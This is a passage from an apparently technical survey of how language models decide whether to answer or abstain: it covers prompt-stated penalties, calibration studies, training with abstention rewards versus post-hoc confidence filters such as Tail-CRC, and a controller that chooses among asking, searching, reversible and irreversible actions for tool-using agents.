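Most of the controllers described so far are separate from the model or need their own training. It would be simpler to state the stakes in the prompt and let the model choose whether to answer or abstain. To test whether this works, researchers put a scoring rule in the prompt, typically 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. They then raise the penalty λ and check whether the model answers fewer of the same questions.

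Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −9, and abstaining scores 0. A model that is 60% sure of its answer should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 = −3 on average. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 1 instead of 9, answering would score 0.2 on average, and the model should answer. When the penalty rises from 1 to 9, the model should therefore switch from answering to abstaining on all questions where its confidence is between 50% and 90%.

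### What happens when the penalty rises

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a test called RiskEval to try penalties from 0.1 to 100 on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). Each model also had to state its confidence.

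The models' average stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for mistakes rose, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But their abstention rate hardly changed either, and they answered almost everything even at the highest penalties. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then kept each answer only if the model's stated confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ), and counted the rest as abstentions, so the models no longer decided when to abstain. These are the results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, so a model that got everything wrong would score close to −1.

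| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
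| Qwen3-Next with thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the outside threshold helped every model, but all ten still scored below zero, lower than a system that never answered would score. Their stated confidence was far too high. Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, had a calibration error of 0.73. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can express their uncertainty but fail to act on it. That explains only part of the low scores on this exam, because the models also misjudged how uncertain they should be. The conclusion fits GPQA Diamond better, where GPT-5-mini's calibration error was 0.09 and the outside threshold raised its score, averaged over all penalties, from 0.252 to 0.320.

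Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar test on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 and a control without any. (The paper's main subject is a training method, Reinforced Hesitation.) The results differed between the three sets of questions:

- On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero. At low penalties this was often reasonable, because the models were right 85% to 96% of the time. A penalty of 100, however, calls for 99% confidence.
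- On MedQA's medical exam questions, no model abstained even once in about 70,000 responses. The models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, even an error rate of 6% gives an average score of about −5.
- On GPQA, several models did respond. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions without a penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100. DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%.

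In one GSM8K response, DeepSeek-V3 noted that a question about two salaries was ambiguous, mentioned the 5-point penalty and wrote out "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then worked out an answer to give if forced to choose, although nothing in the prompt forced it to, and submitted a wrong number.

More capable models have adjusted their caution more. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benchmarks state their scoring rules in this way. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions, stating a reward for abstaining instead of an equivalent penalty for errors. All four models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. At stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, each scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. A simple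 outside check improved the scores at every penalty. For the three positive penalties, the model answered twice, and the system abstained if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. Researchers do not appear to have published such a test on any model released in the second half of 2026, so the newest systems may do better.

### Splitting the decision into steps

To decide well whether to answer, a model has to solve the problem, estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and work out whether answering is worth the risk. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of these steps goes wrong.

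Researchers first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro multiple-choice questions from GPQA under six scoring rules. Under the harshest rule, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models should have refused every question, however confident they were. They refused only 6% to 42%. The models were slightly too cautious when a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. A blind guess among four options would have earned 1.25 points on average, yet they refused 3% to 6% of the questions.

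The models could do the arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the science question with four closed boxes, one of which held a prize, the same models refused 93% to 99% of the time under the harshest rule. They worked out the expected value in 95 of 100 responses to the box problem, but in only 4 of 100 responses to the science questions. In one of the other 96 science responses, the model put its confidence at 95%, with 1 point to gain and 8 to lose, and declined to answer because the loss outweighed the gain, although the expected score for answering was 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55.

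The remedy was to use three separate prompts. The first asks for an answer, the second for the confidence in that answer, and the third supplies both along with the scoring rule and asks whether to submit. With 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, six models averaged:

| Method | MMLU (57 subjects) | MedQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of scoring or refusal | −0.41 | −0.62 | −3.66 |
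| Scoring rule stated | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.39 | −0.60 | −3.43 |
| Three separate prompts | 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 |

Listing the steps in a single prompt achieved almost nothing, and Wu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to follow several instructions at once. When the steps are split across three prompts, the model already has an answer and a probability by the third, so the remaining decision resembles the box problem, which the models handled well. This method needs three model calls per question and can't correct bad confidence estimates. On GPQA, the average score was still far below zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. The last step only compares the probability with a threshold, so ordinary code could also do it, as with the outside threshold in RiskEval.

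### The wording matters more than the stakes

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) shows that a model that abstains often may be reacting only to how the prompt offers abstention, rather than to the stakes. The main experiments tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on general-knowledge questions. The prompt stated the required probability of being right, so the models didn't have to derive it from a penalty.

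At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention, by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

The models already abstained on more than 90% of questions, so they had little room to abstain more. Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the same line, yet the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points. On an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for one version, no fixed belief about the answer could justify the model's decisions across thresholds, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

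In another test, Moon gave the model its own earlier answer, the probability that it was right, and the threshold, so the model only had to compare two numbers and reply with a letter. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The score rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and answer, which is consistent with the box experiment. Wu and colleagues had more success than Moon when they supplied a probability, perhaps because their models were larger and could reason before choosing.

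Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from multiple-choice questions without telling the models. They told them that a right answer would earn 4 points and a wrong one would lose 0.5, 1 or 2. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 triples the confidence needed to justify answering, from 11% to 33%. According to Moon's summary, an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty.

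An operator who adds such a line may therefore get a model that is cautious everywhere, including where guessing would be better. In Moon's experiments, the model answered only 7% of questions when given the line with a threshold of 50%. With an outside threshold on recalibrated confidence scores, it answered 46%, got 71% of those right, and scored clearly higher. At 75%, there was no clear difference between the two methods. The outside threshold depended on suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a less familiar set, it scored worse at 75% than never answering.

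### Using confidence while ignoring the stakes

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, that a model's confidence influences whether it answers. They had GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option factual questions, and measured its confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it abstained on far better than their difficulty or wording did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

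To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, as it ran. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest shift towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

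The experiment shows that researchers can change how often the model abstains by strengthening or weakening a pattern inside it. It is less certain that this pattern represents only confidence. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option, so the pattern probably includes some direct tendency to pick the abstain option. Their estimate that shifts in confidence explain 67% of the effect uses the same gap, which makes that figure hard to interpret.

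Still, confidence can drive abstention in a model that ignores penalties, because the decision has two parts. The model needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right, and a threshold to compare it with. Changing the estimate changes the decision even if the threshold never moves. Here is what a model with a fixed threshold of 77% would do, next to the best choice at three penalties:

| Confidence | Fixed threshold of 77% | Best at λ = 1 | Best at λ = 9 | Best at λ = 99 |
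|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Abstain | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |
| 85% | Answer | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |
| 95% | Answer | Answer | Answer | Abstain |

This model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer each question, but it answers too rarely at the lowest penalty and too often at the higher ones. In an experiment, changing its confidence would strongly affect whether it answers, while changing the penalty would have no effect.

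In the last part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose from 0% to 100%, but GPT-4o abstained more than the instruction called for. When its confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of about 46%. The prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing adviser, apparently with no penalty, which may have made it more attractive. Gemma barely responded to the first version of the prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases. At a stated threshold of 100%, 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions, and the main experiment used the one with the highest abstention rate.

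GPT-4o appears in three of these studies, and its refusal rate varied widely between them. It refused 7% of questions when answering could only lose points, 21% when a mistake lost 100 points, and more than half when the prompt had no numbers but included advice to be safe rather than sorry. The questions also differed between studies, but a model that is cautious under one prompt may not be cautious under another.

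### Does training for reasoning make models less cautious?

Some questions have no right answer, and a model should decline them whatever the penalty. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of such questions, including ones with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects developers train these models on most directly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models show signs of recognising that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so in their final answer.

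A likely cause is the reward used in training for reasoning, which is usually 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that a guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention. A sentence about penalties in the prompt then has to overcome a tendency to guess that was reinforced over thousands of training steps.

It is less clear whether reasoning makes models less responsive to stated penalties, which AbstentionBench didn't vary. Mohamadi and colleagues found reasoning models among the least responsive in their test, but the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested were also reasoning models, and they did adjust. RiskEval allows a closer comparison because it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking. On Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, thinking improved the model's estimates of its chances, reducing the calibration error from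 0.74 to 0.47. But the model still answered nearly every question, and its decisions fitted its stated confidence in only 12% of cases, compared with 18% without thinking.

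## Should caution be trained into a model or added afterwards?

Models respond only weakly to penalties stated in a prompt, but developers can make them cautious in two other ways. They can reward a model during training for abstaining when it is unsure, or they can train it only to solve problems and later add a filter that withholds its doubtful answers.

### Rewarding abstention

Mohamadi and colleagues' Reinforced Hesitation uses the first approach. The training reward is the scoring rule from those prompts, which deducts λ points for a wrong answer. A malformed or unfinished response receives a further or separate penalty that grows with λ. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of λ.

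Mohamadi and colleagues first tried this on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B gave wrong answers to about 15% of the puzzles. Penalties of 1 to 10 cut that to 3% or less, and the models abstained on 60% to 95% of hard puzzles but only roughly 5% to 15% of easy ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles jumped to 97% partway through training before falling back to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

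They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH and tested it on 2,538 other problems:

| Training penalty | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% |

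A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lost hardly any right ones. Going from 5 to 10 was much less efficient, losing 19 points of right answers to avoid 2.5 points of wrong ones. That is still a good trade if a mistake really is ten times as bad as a right answer is good. (The researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report, so the figures may be slightly flattering.)

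At low penalties, the models abstained mostly on problems that the unpenalised model tended to get wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 1 usually abstained on 154 problems, and the unpenalised model got only 33.6% of those right. At a penalty of 10, though, the model abstained on 878 problems, and the unpenalised model got 75.2% of them right. On one puzzle that the unpenalised model always solved, the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained in 72% of its attempts. In some transcripts, it began with the same correct deductions as the unpenalised model, then wrote that it was stuck and gave up.

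Abstention can also serve as a signal to escalate. Mohamadi and colleagues put the five MATH models in a cascade, starting with the most cautious, and took the first answer any of them gave. The cascade got 90.0% of problems right with an average of 1.58 model calls. A vote among 16 answers from the unpenalised model got 91.1% right but used ten times as many calls.

A single model that adjusts to whatever penalty the operator states would be more convenient. The researchers tried to train one by varying the penalty and including it in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better overall. For now, an operator whose penalty changes needs another model.

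### Learning which answers to show

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested both approaches on Qwen3-14B, using short factual questions. To train caution into the model, the researchers used four versions of a reward that takes τ points off every answer, right or wrong, which sets the confidence threshold at τ. To add caution afterwards, they left the original model unchanged and trained a "selector", a copy of the model that estimates whether a proposed answer is correct. They trained the selector on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions and recalibrated its scores on 500 other questions. As a baseline, they asked the original model whether each of its answers was true and recalibrated the resulting scores in the same way.

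These are the average results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, with three training runs for each trained method:

| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Selective error, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's recalibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Trained to abstain, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
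| Trained to abstain, reward fixed at τ = 0.75 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions, made fewer mistakes on them, and beat the baseline in all three runs. Results for the models trained to abstain varied too much between runs to show which version of the reward was best. None of the methods transferred well from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, where all of them scored worse than a system that never answers.

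The comparison is uneven, since the selector trained on 2,000 questions and each abstaining model on only 504, though the abstaining models took about three times as long to train. According to the study, these results don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning, but there is an obstacle. If every attempt in a group is an answer, raising the threshold τ lowers every reward by the same amount. This has no effect, because training compares each attempt only with the others in its group. A model that never abstains may therefore get no push towards abstaining, however high the threshold.

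### Train, freeze, filter

Tail-CRC, Chen and Li's method, keeps the two jobs separate and adds a hard limit on tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-8B usually runs out before it answers. On DAPO, a set of competition mathematics problems, it answers 7.6% of the problems correctly and 0.4% incorrectly. Budget forcing interrupts the model's thinking at about half the limit to leave room for an answer. This raises the share of correct answers to 28.6%, but also raises the share of wrong answers to 10.6%.

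Chen and Li train the model under these conditions on 400 DAPO problems. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. They then freeze the model and build the filter. For each token in the written answer, the surprise $\ell_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The score is the average of the largest tenth of these:

$$S=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ell_{(t)},\qquad k=\lceil 0.1L\rceil,$$

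where $L$ is the number of tokens after the thinking ends and $\ell_{(1)}$ is the largest surprise. In a 20-token answer, the score is the average of the top two. If the model gave those two tokens probabilities of 8% and 22%, their surprises are 2.5 and 1.5 and the score is 2.0. In one of the experiments the cutoff was 1.84, so the system would abstain. Conformal risk control sets the cutoff, using several hundred problems with known answers.

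The score covers the whole written answer because the probability of the final result alone can be misleading. The model gave one wrong integer a probability above 99.9999%, but gave a correct answer containing a square root only 53%. A filter using the final result's probability accepted the wrong answer and rejected the correct one, and the new score reversed both decisions. On Omni-MATH, a harder set whose answers are mostly not plain integers, the new score distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the old score. Concentrating on the most surprising tokens seems to matter less, since a plain average over the answer did better in 18 of 36 settings and worse in the rest.

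### How a penalty can discourage attempts

Chen and Li avoid penalising wrong answers in training because they think a weak model may stop attempting problems. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one problem, of which three are wrong and five run out of tokens. With right-or-wrong rewards, all eight earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer lowers the average reward to −0.375. The unfinished attempts are then 0.375 above average and the wrong ones 0.625 below it, so training favours running out of tokens, even though none of the attempts solves the problem.

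Averaged over many groups, attempts without an answer score above the mean exactly when

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right})+P(\text{wrong})}<\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even precision, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 20% for a penalty of 0.25. A finished model should use the same threshold and abstain below it, but a model that is still learning may need to attempt questions below it to improve.

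To see when this becomes a trap, Chen and Li analyse a simple model of training. Let $a$ be the chance that the system attempts a problem and $q$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. They change over time as

$$\dot a=a(1-a)\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda\big],\qquad \dot q=\kappa(1+\lambda)\,a\,q(1-q).$$

Attempts become rarer while $q$ is below the break-even precision. Success keeps improving, but more slowly as attempts become rarer. κ sets the speed of that improvement relative to changes in $a$. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model learns to solve problems faster than it learns not to try them.

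Suppose the penalty is 1, κ is 0.5 and 20% of attempts succeed at first. The system recovers only if it initially attempts more than 36% of problems. If it starts at 50%, attempts fall for a while, then success passes the break-even precision and both rise towards 100%. If it starts at 25%, attempts die out and success stalls at about 31%. In general, for a starting success rate $q_0$ below the break-even precision $q_c$, the initial attempt rate must exceed

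$$1-e^{-D/\kappa},\qquad D=q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{q_0}+(1-q_c)\ln\frac{1-q_c}{1-q_0}.$$

If solving improves half as fast, the requirement rises from 36% to 59%. With a penalty of 0.25, the break-even precision is only 20%, so the system in the example recovers from any starting point, as it does with no penalty.

Real training may not follow this mechanism. Chen and Li did not fit the equations to their experiments, and they show that a penalty makes right answers increase faster under different assumptions about how training shifts probability between the three outcomes. Before training, Qwen3-8B was already right on 73% of the DAPO problems it answered under budget forcing, above the 50% break-even for a penalty of 1. The argument can therefore apply only to the harder problems in the set.

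In training, the penalised model hardly learned to finish before running out of tokens, though it didn't fall into the trap of giving up. With right-or-wrong rewards, the share of attempts that ran out of tokens fell from 64% to 47%. With a penalty of 1, it fell only from 65% to 63%.

### What each reward produced

Chen and Li trained Qwen3-8B with four rewards. Besides right-or-wrong rewards, they tried penalties of 1 and 0.25, and a penalty of 1 with an instruction that the model could reply by abstaining. These are the results with the 4,096-token limit, where "unanswered" includes attempts that ran out of tokens:

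| Training | DAPO: right | Wrong | Unanswered | Omni-MATH: right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (budget forcing only) | 28.6% | 10.6% | 60.8% | 22.7% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 41.4% | 18.9% | 39.7% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 40.3% |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 50.6% | 23.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Penalty of 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 60.4% | 25.0% | 19.7% | 55.3% |
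| Penalty of 1, abstention offered | 33.4% | 18.2% | 48.4% | 20.0% | 21.0% | 59.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, then filter (Tail-CRC) | 33.9% | 7.1% | 59.0% | 16.7% | 5.8% | 77.5% |

On DAPO, training with a penalty of 1 produced almost the same results as no training. Tail-CRC gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the model trained with that penalty. Its wrong-submission rate was 7.1%, slightly above the 6.5% limit, which the method guarantees only on average.

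The fairer test gives every model its own filter with the same limit. In that test, right answers minus wrong ones came to 26.8% of DAPO problems for the right-or-wrong reward and 19.6% to 21.8% for the others. On Omni-MATH, the right-or-wrong reward reached 10.8% and the others 7.0% to 8.3%, but much of that lead could be chance. Chen and Li trained two models with the right-or-wrong reward and only one with each of the others, so an unlucky run could account for some of the differences.

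Doubling the token limit made the filter's work harder, because the model finished more answers and many of them were wrong:

| Qwen3-8B, 8,192-token limit | DAPO: right | Wrong | Unanswered | Omni-MATH: right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking never interrupted | 35.4% | 0.8% | 63.8% | 17.7% | 5.0% | 77.3% |
| Untrained, budget forcing | 53.2% | 14.6% | 32.2% | 31.0% | 31.3% | 37.7% |
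| Right-or-wrong reward | 57.5% | 26.4% | 16.1% | 38.8% | 41.8% | 19.3% |
| Tail-CRC | 39.1% | 5.9% | 55.0% | 18.0% | 6.5% | 75.5% |

On Omni-MATH, Tail-CRC met its target exactly, giving wrong answers to 6.5% of all problems and right answers to 18.0%. Because it answered only 24.5% of the problems, about 27% of its answers were wrong. That was down from more than half before filtering, but the filter also discarded over half of the right answers.

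The solving skill carried over to programming. With no training on code, the same models solved 62.8% of LiveCodeBench's Python problems at the larger limit, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model. A filter calibrated on 300 programming problems reduced wrong submissions from 11.8% to 4.8% of all problems, with 54.7% still answered correctly. About 8% of the programs submitted after filtering were wrong, so the same limit gave users much more reliable answers on LiveCodeBench than on Omni-MATH.

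### Where the filter falls short

The untrained model in the first row of the last table did slightly better than Tail-CRC when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, scoring 34.6% against 33.2% on DAPO and 12.7% against 11.5% on Omni-MATH. It had no filter and was left to think until it finished or ran out of tokens, yet its error rate stayed below 6.5% on both benchmarks. Running out of tokens worked as an accidental form of abstention, since the problems it couldn't finish were mostly ones it might have got wrong.

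Tail-CRC's main advantage is that it works within a smaller token budget. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it used 43% to 44% less compute than the untrained model did with 8,192, but it scored 7.8 points lower on DAPO and 1.8 points lower on Omni-MATH, where the difference could be due to chance. The results favor Tail-CRC more clearly on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The untrained version of that model rarely finished even within 8,192 tokens, and Tail-CRC beat it by 36.3 points on DAPO and 5.8 on Omni-MATH with half the limit.

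Cutoffs also have to be calibrated on the kind of problem they will be used on. When Chen and Li applied the smaller model's DAPO cutoffs to Omni-MATH, the filter let every finished answer through, and wrong submissions reached 9.8% and 12.8% at the two token limits. Recalibrating on Omni-MATH reduced them to 3.7% and 5.8%. A limit on selective error is even harder to guarantee, at least on difficult problems. Learn then Test certified one in 49 of 72 attempts on DAPO, but only 3 on Omni-MATH.

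Chen and Li originally planned to use the probability of the final result as the score in their DAPO test, but the 8-billion-parameter model missed its targets, with 7.5% wrong submissions. They then adopted the present score and applied it to the same DAPO answers. The Omni-MATH and programming results are better evidence for this score because they come from new problems.

### The case for training caution in

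A filter can only choose among answers that a model has already produced, so it can't steer the model away from lines of reasoning that aren't worth pursuing when mistakes have serious consequences. Mohamadi and colleagues add that a filter needs an accurate probability for every answer, while a model trained with a penalty has the easier task of learning which side of one threshold each problem falls on.

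One experiment gives some evidence for training a model to abstain rather than filtering its answers afterwards. For the filter, the same 4-billion-parameter model was trained to state a calibrated confidence with each answer, and answers with confidence below λ/(1 + λ) were withheld, where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the two methods scored about the same. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the models trained to abstain scored 1.5 to 4.4 points more per 100 MATH problems, and at a penalty of 10 they scored 18.6 more. At that penalty, the two methods gave almost the same share of wrong answers (2.8% and 2.6%), but the model trained to abstain got 62.9% of problems right and the filter only 42.7%.

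Part of that gap comes from a badly placed threshold, because the filter used the stated confidence directly instead of choosing a cutoff from labelled problems. With the looser threshold meant for a penalty of 5, it would have scored 22.9 instead of 16.7 at a penalty of 10, and the gap would have shrunk to about 12 points. That lead is still sizeable, but nobody has run the same comparison against a filter calibrated as carefully as Tail-CRC.

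The experiments that counted against penalties also tested them under rather unfavourable conditions. Chen and Li gave 0 points for abstaining and for running out of tokens, so the model had no reason to decline promptly. Reinforced Hesitation penalises unfinished responses, which removes the incentive to use up the budget, but training still collapsed on the puzzles at a penalty of 20. A developer could reduce this risk further by training the model to solve problems first and introducing the penalty only once its precision is above break-even.

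On medical questions, trained caution transferred better than the filters did. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA's short questions, then tested it on MedQA's long descriptions of patients. With a penalty of 5, at least 83% of the model's answers had to be right for answering to score at least as well as abstaining. The model trained with that penalty got 87.0% of its answers right on MedMCQA and 85.7% on MedQA, but it answered only 7% of the MedMCQA questions and 6% of the MedQA questions. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on more than 99%. None of the medical models reached the 91% accuracy that this penalty requires, so abstaining may have been sensible, but it may also have been the trap that Chen and Li describe, and the results can't show which.

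A developer can combine the two approaches, because a filter can be added after any kind of training. On Omni-MATH at the larger token limit, the model trained with a penalty of 1 kept 4.0 points more right answers after filtering than the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7). At the smaller limit, even the untrained model with a filter came within 0.2 points of Tail-CRC's score. Under a strict limit on errors, the number of right answers that the filter can recognise matters more than the total number of problems the model can solve.

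The filter is more practical for an operator whose limits may change. Chen and Li estimate that generating 300 calibration answers with the larger model costs less than a dollar in computation, not counting obtaining correct labels. After that, a new limit requires only a new cutoff. Training each of the medical models for a single penalty took 21 to 33 hours of GPU time. If the penalty is known and stable, training with it seems worth trying, but the operator should still calibrate a filter afterwards, because rewarding caution doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

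## Can a controller choose better actions for an agent that uses tools?

An agent is a model that works towards a goal by calling tools. A filter can withhold a doubtful answer before anyone relies on it, but an agent also edits files, makes bookings and sends messages, and a message can't be withheld once it has been sent. The agent's controller therefore has to account for whether a mistake could be undone, and decide whether to gather more information before acting.

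Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel "the meeting with Alex", but the calendar has two such meetings. The agent is 80% sure which one the user means. Asking would remove the doubt but lose 0.5 points. If the agent can archive the meeting, a mistake loses only the 1 point of work needed to restore it. The expected loss from archiving without asking is 0.2 points, so the agent should go ahead. If the agent can only delete the meeting and notify the guests, a mistake loses 20 points. The expected loss without asking is then 4 points, so the agent should ask.

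Each action also affects later ones. A search of old emails might make the question unnecessary, while deleting a meeting might remove the entry that would have exposed the mistake. The value of an action therefore depends on how the rest of the task goes. Ordinary logs are a poor guide to that value because they record only what happened after the action the agent took, not what would have happened after the alternatives.

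### Copying the environment to try every action

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, obtained the missing outcomes by copying the agent's environment and trying each alternative. They used the results to train SURE-Act, a controller that chooses among four kinds of action:

- ask the user for clarification or missing information;
- search, which means looking something up without changing anything;
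- act reversibly, making a change that the agent can undo;
- commit irreversibly, making a change that it can't.

The controller picks only the kind of action. The agent, whose weights stay fixed, then writes the question or the tool call. The controller aims for the largest value of

$$U(a)=p_{\text{success}}(a)-\lambda_c\,c(a)-\eta\,p_{\text{critical}}(a),$$

where $p_{\text{success}}$ is the chance of completing the task and $c$ is the expected cost of the interaction. A critical error occurs when the environment accepts an irreversible action that lacks the required authorisation, and $p_{\text{critical}}$ is the chance of one. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\eta$ were both 1 in the main experiments.

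The training data came from ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for multi-step tasks. At each decision point, the researchers copied the environment once for each available kind of action. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that kind of action for one turn, then let it choose its own actions for the rest of the task. In the calendar example, an agent forced to search first might complete the task at an interaction cost of 0.2, for a utility of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If forced to delete first, it might remove the wrong meeting without permission at an interaction cost of 0.1, for a utility of 0 − 0.1 − 1 = −1.1.

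This produced 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points, in 82 families of related tasks. A small language model learned to predict success, cost and critical errors from the last twelve turns of the interaction. For a new decision, its predictions might look like this:

| Action | Success | Interaction cost | Critical error | Utility if η = 1 | Utility if η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which meeting | 90% | 0.30 | 1% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
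| Search old emails | 85% | 0.15 | 3% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Archive the likelier meeting | 70% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Delete the likelier meeting | 60% | 0.05 | 30% | 0.25 | −2.45 |

The controller should search at a weight of 1 and ask at a weight of 10. Searching has some risk because the agent may still delete the wrong meeting afterwards. In the real data, critical errors followed 3% to 5% of forced actions of each kind, including searches.

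The labels are noisy because each comes from a single run. When the researchers repeated the process, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. This noise is a particular problem for SURE-Act because its training includes a ranking term, which pushes the controller to score the better action higher. Liu and colleagues prove that this term favours whichever action wins more often, however badly it sometimes loses. Suppose committing beats searching by 0.1 in 89% of runs and loses by 0.9 in the other 11%. Searching is slightly better on average, but the ranking term would train the controller to commit, even though SURE-Act is meant to avoid rare, serious mistakes.

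The labels also depend on the grader. On a second benchmark, τ²-bench, the researchers stopped each copy after a fixed number of turns, and the grader gave zero to any task that hadn't ended naturally. Only handing the task over ended it, so no other action could score above zero. The resulting controllers handed the task over at all 6,771 decisions.

### Better scores, more critical errors

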